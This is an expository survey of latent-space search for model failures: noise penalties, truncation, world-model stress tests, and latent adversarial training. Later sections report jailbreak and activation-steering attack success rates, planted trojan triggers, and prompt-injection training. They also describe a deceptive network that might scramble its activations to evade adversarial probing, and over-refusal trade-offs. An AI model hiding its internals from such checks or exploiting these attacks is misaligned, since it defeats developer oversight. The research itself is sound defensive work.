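Other methods add a penalty to the search's objective when the latent vector stops resembling a Gaussian draw. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, compare the main kinds. One is a length penalty used by ReNO, a method that adjusts the noise of one-step image generators to raise a score such as aesthetic quality. The length of a Gaussian vector x with D coordinates follows a chi distribution, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of its density:

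$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\|x\|^2}{2} - (D-1)\log\|x\| + c$$

The penalty is smallest at a length of √(D − 1). If a vector's length differs from this by a small amount δ, the penalty rises by about δ² in any dimension, so being 3 too long adds about 9 whether D is 512 or a million. Vectors drawn from the input distribution rarely differ by even 2, so the penalty excludes almost none of them. But it also excludes the short vectors that some generators handle well, and it has no effect on models such as StyleGAN that rescale their inputs.

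A length penalty cannot remove a pattern. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}(x) = \left(1 - \frac{D-1}{\|x\|^2}\right)x$$

which points along x itself, so following it only stretches or shrinks the vector.

Moment penalties, like the one in Pasquini and colleagues' attack, compare the average powers of the coordinates with those of a standard Gaussian. If mₙ is the average n-th power of the coordinates and μₙ is its Gaussian value, the version that Hwang and colleagues use is

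$$\Big|\,|m_n|^{1/n} - \mu_n^{1/n}\,\Big|$$

The penalty for n = 2 equals the error in length divided by √D, so it is another length penalty. The penalty for n = 1 detects a small shift shared by all coordinates, which a length test easily misses. The penalties for n = 3 and n = 4 detect skewed values and too many extreme values, respectively. *InpaintSLat*, the method for completing 3D objects described above, penalizes departures in the same four properties.

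Moments don't depend on the order of the coordinates, and coordinates with equal values receive equal gradients. A checkerboard of two values therefore stays a checkerboard as the values change. Hwang and colleagues observed this with FLUX, an image generator whose noise has 65,536 numbers. They started from a checkerboard and minimized one penalty at a time. After 10,000 steps, the pattern was still strong under penalties on length, on mean and variance, and on kurtosis.

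Their remedy adds a penalty on the power spectrum, which describes how the noise's energy is distributed over frequencies. A Fourier transform turns x into D frequency components x̂ₖ. In genuine noise, the magnitude of a component divided by √D averages about 0.886 and varies widely around that value. Forcing every magnitude to the average would itself be unnatural, so the method averages these scaled magnitudes in batches of 16 and compares each batch average aⱼ with a target of 0.875. With N batches, the penalty is

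$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left|a_j - 0.875\right|$$

This penalty, combined with the first two moments, turned the checkerboard into noise from which FLUX generated a clean picture of a guitar. An alternative penalty on the covariance took about 50 times as long and left some visible structure.

It is not obvious why this worked. Hwang and colleagues shuffle the coordinates before computing the spectrum, and a shuffled checkerboard has a spectrum as flat as that of noise, so the pattern does not raise the penalty. If the shuffle changes from step to step, each gradient pushes the coordinates in a different direction, which may scramble the pattern much as adding noise would. Hwang and colleagues warn that a low penalty does not guarantee a Gaussian vector.

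They also tested whether the penalty limits reward hacking, in which a search raises a score by exploiting flaws in the network that computes it. When they optimized an aesthetic score for 500 steps without a penalty, two other quality scores fell steadily. With the combined penalty, all three scores were higher than with any rival penalty. But networks also compute the two other scores, so the experiment does not establish that people would find the images valid.

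The table compares these constraints with truncation.

| Constraint | What it excludes | What it lets through | Valid failures it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Single extreme values | Long vectors and patterns | Those from genuine draws with one large coordinate |
| Length | Vectors that are too long or too short | Patterns and small shifts | Those from short vectors that the generator handles well |
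| First four moments | Shifted, skewed or heavy-tailed values | The same values in any order | Few, if the limits allow for chance variation |
| Power spectrum, without shuffling | Stripes and smooth patterns | Wrongly distributed values in random order | Few, if the limits allow for chance variation |
| Truncation | Vectors far from the average | Bad images near the average | Those that need unusual features |

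None of these constraints can exclude an ordinary vector just for producing a broken image, but the latent reweighting described earlier can, because it learns from the images.

### Truncation in a search for failures

Merabishvili and colleagues tested whether truncation improves the failures a search finds, using StyleGAN2 models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search generates an image of one class, then mixes in the style vector of a rival class at selected layers. A binary search finds the smallest amount of mixing that changes the classifier's prediction. An automatic filter discards results that differ too much from the starting image.

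For each setting, two people looked at 25 of the resulting images. They knew the intended class but not the amount of truncation, and decided together whether each image was a valid example of that class, so their answers cover both validity and label preservation. In the table, variety is the average perceptual distance between the confirmed images, and a lower ψ means stronger truncation.

| Truncation ψ | MNIST: confirmed of 25 | MNIST: variety | Fashion MNIST: confirmed of 25 | CIFAR-10: confirmed of 25 | CIFAR-10: variety |
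|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0.194 | 23 | 13 | 0.424 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.224 | 24 | 13 | 0.404 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.215 | 25 | 16 | 0.400 |
| 0.7 | 14 | 0.190 | 25 | 15 | 0.406 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 24 | 17 | 0.383 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 25 | 16 | 0.338 |

On MNIST, truncation at 0.6 raised the number of confirmed failures from 11 to 20 and reduced variety by about a fifth. If the cases are independent, a difference this large has about a 2 percent chance of arising by luck. That is moderate evidence at best, because 0.6 was the best of five settings and the counts went up and down across those settings. The increase from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could easily be chance. On Fashion MNIST, people accepted almost everything even without truncation, so there was little to improve.

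Truncation did not make failures harder to find. On CIFAR-10, the search needed 275 starting vectors to collect its 25 cases without truncation, but only 158 with truncation at 0.6. This may be because the search mixes in a rival class, which leads it to the border between classes even from a typical image.

An adaptive version truncates each starting vector just enough for its image to pass the automatic checks. On MNIST it produced 15 confirmed failures from 161 starting vectors, compared with 20 from 455 at a fixed 0.6, and its images were the most varied of all. Twelve of the 15 came from vectors that had failed the checks without truncation. On CIFAR-10 the adaptive version produced 13 confirmed failures from 255 starting vectors and had no clear benefit.

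A simpler search only lowers ψ, without mixing, until the classifier's answer changes. People confirmed 19 of its 25 MNIST cases. One began as the invalid image mentioned earlier, which had counted as a pass for the classifier. Truncating it to ψ = 0.55 produced a recognizable digit, which the classifier got wrong.

### Steering a world model with three penalties

Seo and colleagues combine several constraints in StressDream, which searches for failures in video world models. These models predict what a robot or car would see after a given sequence of actions. The search keeps the actions fixed and adjusts the starting noise ε until the predicted video shows an event such as a spill. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about a video, supplies the score:

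$$\log p(\text{yes} \mid \text{video}, \text{question}) - \log p(\text{no} \mid \text{video}, \text{question})$$

The search maximizes this score plus a plausibility term:

$$-\lambda_1\left(\|\varepsilon\| - \sqrt{D}\right)^2 - \frac{\lambda_2}{k}\left\|\hat{\Sigma} - I\right\|_F^2 - \frac{\lambda_3}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left(\hat{p}_b - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

The three parts correspond to the three statistics described earlier: length, correlations within shuffled blocks of k numbers, and energy across frequencies. The matrix Σ̂ contains the average product of the numbers at each pair of positions within a block, and for independent Gaussian noise it should be close to the identity matrix I. In the last part, p̂_b is the average energy in frequency band b, and p̄ is the average over all B bands. Because a strong enough score could outweigh a penalty, the search also rescales the noise to length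 √D whenever its length differs from √D by more than 3.

Following the score's gradient back through 50 sampling steps takes a lot of memory, so Seo and colleagues take the gradient with respect to the finished video and apply it, rescaled, directly to the noise. On a robot model small enough to test both methods, this shortcut raised the score but the full gradient did not, possibly because of numerical errors over so many steps.

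#### A toy car with known dynamics

Seo and colleagues tested whether predicted failures could really happen, using a simulated car whose steering command reverses with probability 0.2 at each moment. A run fails if the car enters a circle in the middle of the scene. They trained a small world model on 4,000 random runs, then tested it on 5,000 combinations of starting position and actions. They ran the true simulator 10,000 times for each combination and labelled failure as possible if it occurred at least once.

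With the penalties, the search found most of the possible failures and raised few false alarms. Without them, it often predicted failures for runs the simulator had labelled safe. Random sampling raised few false alarms but missed many possible failures, even with ten samples per prediction.

Some of the false alarms may have been extremely rare failures. A crash that requires ten reversals in a row has a probability of about one in ten million, so it would almost certainly not appear in 10,000 simulations. The model also uses a new noise vector for each moment. Each vector can be ordinary on its own even when the whole sequence is very unlikely, so penalties on single vectors do not limit how improbable a predicted run can be.

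Seo and colleagues also removed the penalties one at a time and used a separate network to estimate how far the generated images were from the training data. A lower score means the images are closer to that data.

| Method | Distance score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 167.1 |
| Search with all three penalties | 171.7 |
| Without the frequency penalty | 172.2 |
| Without the correlation penalty | 187.3 |
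| Without the length penalty | 206.1 |
| Without any penalty | 696.6 |
| Classifier guidance | 194.5 |

The length penalty mattered most, and the frequency penalty hardly changed the images. With all three penalties, the noise had a flatter spectrum than genuine noise, because the frequency penalty is lowest for a perfectly flat spectrum and genuine noise is always a little uneven. Classifier guidance, in the last row, starts from an ordinary draw and steers the later sampling steps. Its images still moved away from the training data, so starting from ordinary noise is not enough to prevent this if the method interferes later.

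#### Driving and robot tasks

For the large models, Seo and colleagues limit each search step to a distance of 1. In the driving model, which has 921,600 noise numbers, two independent draws of the noise are about 1,360 apart. A 20-step search moves a distance of at most 20, apart from any rescaling, so they describe it as local refinement.

Even a move this short can leave the typical set without triggering a penalty. Suppose the search adds a fixed pattern of length 20 that looks like noise. The total length grows by only about 0.2, and the correlations and frequencies barely change. But in real noise the component along any fixed pattern has a standard deviation of 1, so the new vector is about 20 standard deviations from the average in that direction. The penalties still helped in practice on driving scenes, where video quality declined in later steps, but less than without them.

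The robot experiments used recorded attempts at six tasks, such as putting a knife in a bowl or pouring coffee beans. For 100 attempts that had failed, the model predicted failure 54 percent of the time without steering and 94 percent with it, according to people who judged the videos. Steering also led the model to predict failure for some attempts that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues reasonably reply that a risky action can succeed by luck, but the rate of false alarms remains unknown.

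They then used the predictions to train a robot policy on 40 successful demonstrations per task. They gave a weight of 1 to demonstrations that still succeeded under steering and 0.1 to those that the search could turn into failures. In trials on the real robot, success rose from 39 to 71 percent. This is strong evidence that the predicted failures contained useful information, because the trials did not involve the generator. The result supports the method as a whole and not the penalties in particular, since they did not train a policy using steering without penalties.

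#### What "plausible" means here

Seo and colleagues call an outcome plausible if the world model's own distribution supports it. Steering made coffee beans spill from an open bag but not from a closed one, which agrees with common sense. But when they tried to steer a version of the driving model that had never trained on collisions into a crash, the other car vanished in one scene, and the videos matched the description of a crash less well than random videos from a version that had trained on collisions.

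The penalties therefore did not prevent a physically impossible video, and the search missed a failure that happens on real roads. A developer who tested a braking system with that model could wrongly conclude that the system never crashes. Seo and colleagues acknowledge both limits and recommend training world models on more failures and rare events.

### Constraining the images instead

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that restricting the noise cannot be enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. They state as a proposition that close noise vectors do not necessarily lead to close image distributions.

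Their proof uses a process that starts from a number z and, at each of T steps, multiplies the current value by θ and adds fresh noise of variance σ². The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the results from two starting values is

$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

For any given θ, this goes to zero as the starting values approach each other. With θ = 1.1, σ = 1 and many steps, it is about 0.1 times the squared distance between them, so starting values 0.01 apart give nearly identical distributions. In this example, then, similar noise does produce similar results. The proof shows only that no single bound holds for every model, because θ can be arbitrarily large.

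This is still a concern in practice, because the slopes of many sampling steps can multiply and make a diffusion model very sensitive to its noise. Zhai and colleagues show pairs of nearly equal noise vectors that produce clearly different pictures. But a different picture isn't necessarily worse, and a tester may want the search to reach it.

MIRA adds a penalty that compares the new noise z with the original noise z₀ throughout sampling:

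$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t \mid z_0)\|^2 - \|s(x_t \mid z)\|^2\right)$$

Here s is the model's score, which is its noise prediction with the sign reversed and the scale changed. Zhai and colleagues derive the penalty as an approximation to an upper bound on the divergence between the two image distributions. Unlike a true divergence, this difference can be negative, and the search can lower its loss by making the second term larger. The penalty therefore controls the images only indirectly, and its usefulness has to be judged by results.

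The main comparison is with DNO, which optimizes the noise under a penalty meant to keep it close to Gaussian. When the goal was a dark picture, DNO made a white cat disappear into an almost black image, while MIRA kept the cat. MIRA's images were also closer to ordinary Stable Diffusion images, with a measured distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO. In a survey, 100 volunteers preferred MIRA's images in 80 percent of comparisons, but the figure was only 56 percent with the larger model SDXL. Zhai and colleagues do not report whether DNO's final noise was still typical, so its bad images could come from a penalty that was too weak.

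MIRA also raised the aesthetic score much less than DNO did. The average was 5.37 for ordinary Stable Diffusion images, 5.65 with MIRA and 9.04 with DNO. Generating 50 random images and keeping the best scored 6.11 in a third of MIRA's time, using only draws from the prior. Optimization was more useful when random images rarely had the desired property. For darkness, MIRA scored 0.89, while the best of 50 random images scored 0.35.

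A penalty on moving away from the original image helps preserve the label, because an image that stays close to a 9 is likely to remain a 9. But it also makes the search less likely to find genuine failures that look different from the starting image, and finding those was a main reason for using a generator.

### Leaving the noise unchanged

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, which criticized the evolutionary loop for letting noise vectors grow, avoids the problem by adapting an additional network that influences the diffusion model instead of searching the noise. The starting noise remains an ordinary random draw, so it needs no box constraint or penalty.

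This moves the risk to the added network's weights, which the search now chooses. Some choices may steer the diffusion model into states it wasn't trained on. The results for classifier guidance on the toy car show that this can happen even with ordinary noise. No test of the noise would detect it, so human judgments of the images matter even more for this kind of method.

### Real failures that a constraint can hide

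A constraint that keeps images typical can, like the validators discussed earlier, remove the unusual inputs on which classifiers often fail, such as digits with very thick strokes. The search will then find fewer failures even though the classifier is no better.

Truncation carries the greatest risk. Suppose a very thick stroke appears only when the style vector is at least three standard deviations from the average in one direction. If that component is roughly Gaussian, about one draw in 740 has the thick stroke. With ψ = 0.6, the vector would have to be at least five standard deviations out before truncation, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. Losing these images would barely change Merabishvili and colleagues' measure of variety, because it averages over all pairs of confirmed images.

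One tool that Merabishvili and colleagues list has the opposite aim. Dola, McDaniel and colleagues designed *CIT4DNN* (2024) to generate diverse and rare inputs by applying combinatorial testing to a latent space. In ordinary software, combinatorial testing divides each setting into a few ranges and tests every combination of ranges for, say, each pair of settings at least once. This finds faults that appear only when two unusual settings coincide.

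The same reasoning applies to latent coordinates. Two particular coordinates both exceed 2.5 in only about one Gaussian draw in 26,000, so 10,000 random tests would probably miss the combination, but a tester can set both values directly. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, setting both to 2.5 adds about 10 to the vector's squared length, less than one standard deviation of the squared length across random draws. A length penalty would therefore barely change such a vector, but truncation at 0.5 would halve both values and could remove the feature they produce.

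With only ten latent numbers, the same change adds more than two standard deviations to the squared length, so a strict length limit would reject many of these vectors. Training may also have included too few similar vectors for the generator to produce good images from them. People then have to look at the images to check whether the limit is removing scribbles or valid digits that the classifier gets wrong.

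## When a failure on an unrealistic input still matters

According to step 4 of the argument, a failure on an unrealistic image is weak evidence about how the target model handles real ones. Whether that is a problem depends on the purpose of the search. A tester may want to estimate how often the target fails in use, find inputs that an attacker could send, or train the target to be safe on a wider range of inputs than it will receive in use. A scribble that a digit classifier labels "7" is useless for estimating the failure rate, but an attacker might send it, and it might make a good training example.

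### Failure rates and attackers

The failure rate in use is an average over the inputs that users submit:

$$\Pr_{x \sim p_{\text{use}}}[f(x) \text{ is wrong}]$$

An image that no user submits has no weight in this average. Estimating the failure rate requires random samples of real use. Search results can't provide that estimate, even without the broken images, because a search looks for failures regardless of how common they are. It might find forty clear 9s that the classifier gets wrong, whether the failure rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

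A failure on an unrealistic input can matter if an attacker is able to send that input. Someone who uploads files to a digit classifier can send any array of pixels, including a scribble, while someone whose handwriting goes through a scanner has fewer options. The tester also has to decide what the right response would be. A bank that reads cheques automatically would want the system to reject a scribble, so confidently reading one as a "7" is a weakness.

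For language models, the boundary is sharper. Users send text, but anyone who has the network's weights can also change its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) compared attacks on text and on activations, using 572 harmful requests. The text attack made the model's answer begin with the word "Here". The other attack used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations, to suppress refusals.

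| Model | Text attack succeeds | Steering succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 93% | 99% |
| The same model after latent adversarial training | 0% | 91% |

Anyone can carry out the steering attack on the second model if a company publishes the weights, but users cannot if the company offers the model only through a chat window. Other text attacks may still work through the chat window.

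### Training against failures that no known input triggers

The training method in the table's second row deliberately uses internal states that may be unrealistic. Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs on which a network does badly and trains the network on them, so it can only fix failures that the search finds. Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed searching the network's activations instead. ("Latent" here refers to these activations and not to a generator's input vector.)

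Jermyn calls the network being trained the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input as usual. The Surgeon, which can be a simple optimizer, then looks for a change to the Agent's activations that makes the output bad. Training updates the Agent to behave well despite that change.

Suppose a network misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a cryptographic problem that nobody can solve. No search over inputs will trigger the failure. But the network may have a few activations that detect a valid solution, and the Surgeon can switch them on without knowing the solution.

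The Surgeon needs limits, because with access to the final layer it could force the Agent to output any forbidden word, whatever the Agent had learned. Jermyn suggests keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10 percent of the activations in a layer, and limiting the size of each change. The limits are too loose if the Surgeon always wins.

Jermyn also thinks the training has to start early, because a network that already deceives its developers might scramble its activations so that the Surgeon finds nothing to switch. One reader asked whether the method would push even an honest network to scramble its activations to resist the Surgeon. Stephen Casper, who later tested the method, replied that a network could do this actively only if it knew and could manipulate its own activations. That doesn't fully answer the question, because gradient updates might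 favour activations that are hard to tamper with even if the network has no such aim.

### Results against ordinary adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into an early part f and a later part g, and trained it to minimize

$$\sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

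Here δ is the change to the activations and ε limits its size. Ordinary adversarial training adds δ to the input x instead. Casper and colleagues wanted to protect the network against failures its developers had not foreseen, not against attackers who can alter activations.

To imitate such failures, Casper and colleagues planted trojans (hidden triggers that cause a chosen wrong output) in each network, then trained it further on data without triggers. The table compares the two methods by the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean performance and robustness. They give no such figures for text generation.

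| Task | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 18 unfamiliar kinds of attack | Latent training gained 68% more |
| | Triggers in the form of a patch | Latent training gained 68% more |
| | Triggers in the form of a natural feature | Latent training gained 1.5% more |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | Attacks written by people | Latent training gained 1.1% more |
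| | Triggers | Latent training gained 1.0% more |
| Generating text, Anthropic dataset | Triggers | Latent training better |
| Generating text, BeaverTails dataset | Triggers | Ordinary training better |

The large gains are all on images. In the text tasks, both methods trained on artificial states, because gradients cannot adjust words directly. Even the "ordinary" method changed word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the network. Casper and colleagues also tried latent training at several layers and kept the best one, a choice that ordinary training doesn't offer. With some settings, both methods made a language model more susceptible to its trigger.

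Casper and colleagues acknowledge that real inputs cannot produce every internal state, because the mapping from one layer to the next is not usually surjective. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) calls a function surjective if every output has an input that produces it. An attention layer whose value matrix is not invertible, for example, can only produce outputs within a limited subspace. Casper and colleagues see the extra states as an advantage, since they may expose failures that a search over inputs would miss.

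### What it costs to train on too much

Let S be the set of internal states that real inputs can produce, and T the set that training covers. If S lies inside T, then

$$\max_{h \in S} \mathcal{L}(g(h)) \;\le\; \max_{h \in T} \mathcal{L}(g(h))$$

T over-estimates the set of real inputs, since it contains all of them along with some unreachable states. A network that behaves safely on all of T therefore behaves safely on every real input, and the unreachable states do not weaken that conclusion.

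In practice, T may not contain all of S. Latent training covers a small region around each training example, and a trigger may produce a state outside all of these regions. The search can also fail to find the worst δ. The inequality concerns only the worst case, so it gives no failure rate. A failure that remains in T could correspond to a common input or to no input at all.

Training on a wide set can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for several methods. Targeted latent training pushes the activations toward one fixed harmful answer and teaches the model to refuse anyway. The paper's own method finds 64 directions that change the model's later activations strongly and in different ways. In the table, "harm" is the average score across seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts that get around a model's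 safety training), and "refusals" is the share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model refused. Lower is better for both.

| Training | Llama-3-8B: harm | Refusals | Qwen2.5-7B: harm | Refusals | Mistral-7B: harm | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.7 | 10% | 29.4 | 6% | 50.8 | 1% |
| Targeted latent training | 6.6 | 38% | 10.2 | 22% | 12.7 | 5% |
| Distributional training | 6.3 | 27% | 8.7 | 15% | 10.9 | 3% |
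| 64 directions | 4.2 | 20% | 4.1 | 12% | 5.3 | 4% |

Every method made the models safer and more reluctant to answer. But all three models refused less when trained with the most varied perturbations than with targeted training, so a wider range of perturbations need not increase refusals. On Qwen, raising the perturbation size above 15 slightly weakened the defence and clearly increased refusals. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to activations leaving their normal distribution, which is plausible, but the experiment measured only these effects. The best size for the other two models was 1.5, a tenth as large, which supports Casper and colleagues' complaint that perturbation size is hard to interpret.

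Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) introduced distributional training in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. They point out that adversarially trained models can resist elaborate attacks and still answer a harmful request when it is translated or put in the past tense. They argue that existing methods search thoroughly for the worst change near each training prompt but do too little to ensure that those prompts cover natural language. With a limited budget, they prefer to train on prompts likely to draw out harmful answers.

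Chen, Wang and colleagues' method uses a text diffusion model to write many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. It then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts, so the changes are still artificial but start from more realistic inputs. In their tests, models trained this way resisted jailbreaks better than models given targeted latent training in 19 of 21 comparisons, and every model refused fewer harmless requests.

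Training on artificial perturbations can also bring no benefit. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model reading it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on attacks that included ten freely adjustable embeddings, in six configurations. Injections succeeded 2.2 to 7.0 percent of the time after this training, compared with 1.8 percent after training on plain text attacks. In one configuration, the model scored 25.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 46.7 percent after training on text attacks. They used text for their remaining experiments, partly because real attackers send text. The comparison did not include the stronger, adaptive attacks they used elsewhere, so training on embedding attacks might still have helped against those.

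### Do perturbed activations leave the range of real ones?

Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. The result covers random steering vectors and the usual kind, which is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. But prompts are countable and activations are continuous, so even a tiny random change to an activation would almost surely give one that no prompt produces. A harmful activation that no prompt produces exactly could still lie very close to one that a prompt does produce, and Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

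Experiments on three small models tried every token (a word or piece of a word) at each position and compared the resulting activations with the steered ones. No token's activations came close, and the nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt. Long prompts filled with examples of harmful answers did get the model to comply, but they moved its activations further from the steered ones. Similar behaviour can therefore come from quite different internal states, and training against one may not protect against another.

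Changes to embeddings show the same pattern. *MixAT* (2025), which trains on both text attacks and embedding attacks, notes that altered embeddings generally don't correspond to any token. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) mapped altered embeddings back to their nearest tokens and recovered the original text every time, even though the model's internal representations had changed substantially.

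Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common ways of editing activations all moved them away from their natural distribution. This can happen in two dimensions if natural states fill a disc of radius r and an edit combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), is outside the disc, at r√2 from the centre, even though both coordinates are in range. Casper and colleagues clipped activations to the range seen in the current batch, a box constraint that would allow such a combination.

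Moving activations outside their natural distribution doesn't always matter. If the next layer multiplies activations by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result. Grant and colleagues contrast this with changes that activate pathways natural inputs don't use, which can mislead a researcher studying how the network normally works. In latent adversarial training, such a pathway might be a trojan that some trigger would activate, which the Surgeon should find. It might also be a pathway that no input can activate, and training on it would waste capacity.

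Some edits are much milder. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compared edited activations in Gemma 3 with the originals. Their lengths differed by at most about 10 percent, within the usual variation between natural activations, and their cosine similarity was above 0.99. The similarity is weaker evidence that the edits were mild, because 95 percent of natural pairs scored at least 0.997. As with tests of latent vectors, an activation can pass both checks and still be unusual in some other way.

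These experiments used steering, other edits, or changes to embeddings. There are few measurements of how far the perturbations chosen by latent adversarial training stray in deeper layers.

### When a system searches against its own model

Some systems run an adversarial search as part of their normal operation. A planner that picks actions by their predicted result will exploit errors in its prediction model, as the robot planners described earlier did when longer searches produced worse plans. These errors matter even though no user would submit the inputs that trigger them, because the planner's own search finds those inputs.

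This possibility is central to a debate among writers on AI risk about whether image generators are evidence that AI can learn human values. An older worry was that an AI might learn those values with one essential part missing and cause a disaster by pursuing the rest. Optimists point out that generators trained on photographs produce convincing faces, nostrils included, although nobody gave them a list of facial features. They suggest that models may be able to learn other human concepts, including values, just as completely.

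Critics reply that drawing a face and maximizing a "face" score are different operations:

$$x \sim p(x \mid \text{face}) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad x^* = \arg\max_x s(x)$$

Sampling returns a typical example of what the model learned. Maximizing the score returns the image that the scoring network s scores highest, even if that score is wrong. Even with a perfect model of probability, the most probable point can be atypical, as the origin is for a high-dimensional standard Gaussian.

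The optimists answer that nobody has to maximize the score. Sampling under a condition, such as a text prompt, already produces useful images unlike any in the training data. The critics doubt that this extends to tasks where a system must do much better than its training examples. Suppose random button presses win a video game once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. A million random games will include no wins, so if a user asks a model trained on them for a winning game, the output depends on how the model extrapolates. The critics expect developers who want better-than-human results to turn to optimization.

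A compromise is to keep the highest-scoring of n random samples, as in the earlier comparison with MIRA. If a fraction p of random samples are broken images, the chance that the selected image is broken is at most np. With 50 samples and one broken image in 10,000, that is at most one in 200. This bound doesn't apply to a gradient search, which can reach images that sampling would never produce. But choosing among 50 samples will rarely find anything as unusual as a winning game.

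Better scoring networks may narrow the gap between sampling and maximizing. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, adversarially trained image classifiers and then altered photographs to change the classifiers' answers. The alterations were less than a quarter of the typical difference between two photographs, yet they also changed what people said they saw, while random alterations of the same size did not. The search against these classifiers therefore found changes that were meaningful to people. But it stayed close to real photographs, and the training relied on knowing the correct label for each altered image. A planner that considers actions nobody has tried may have no such labels.
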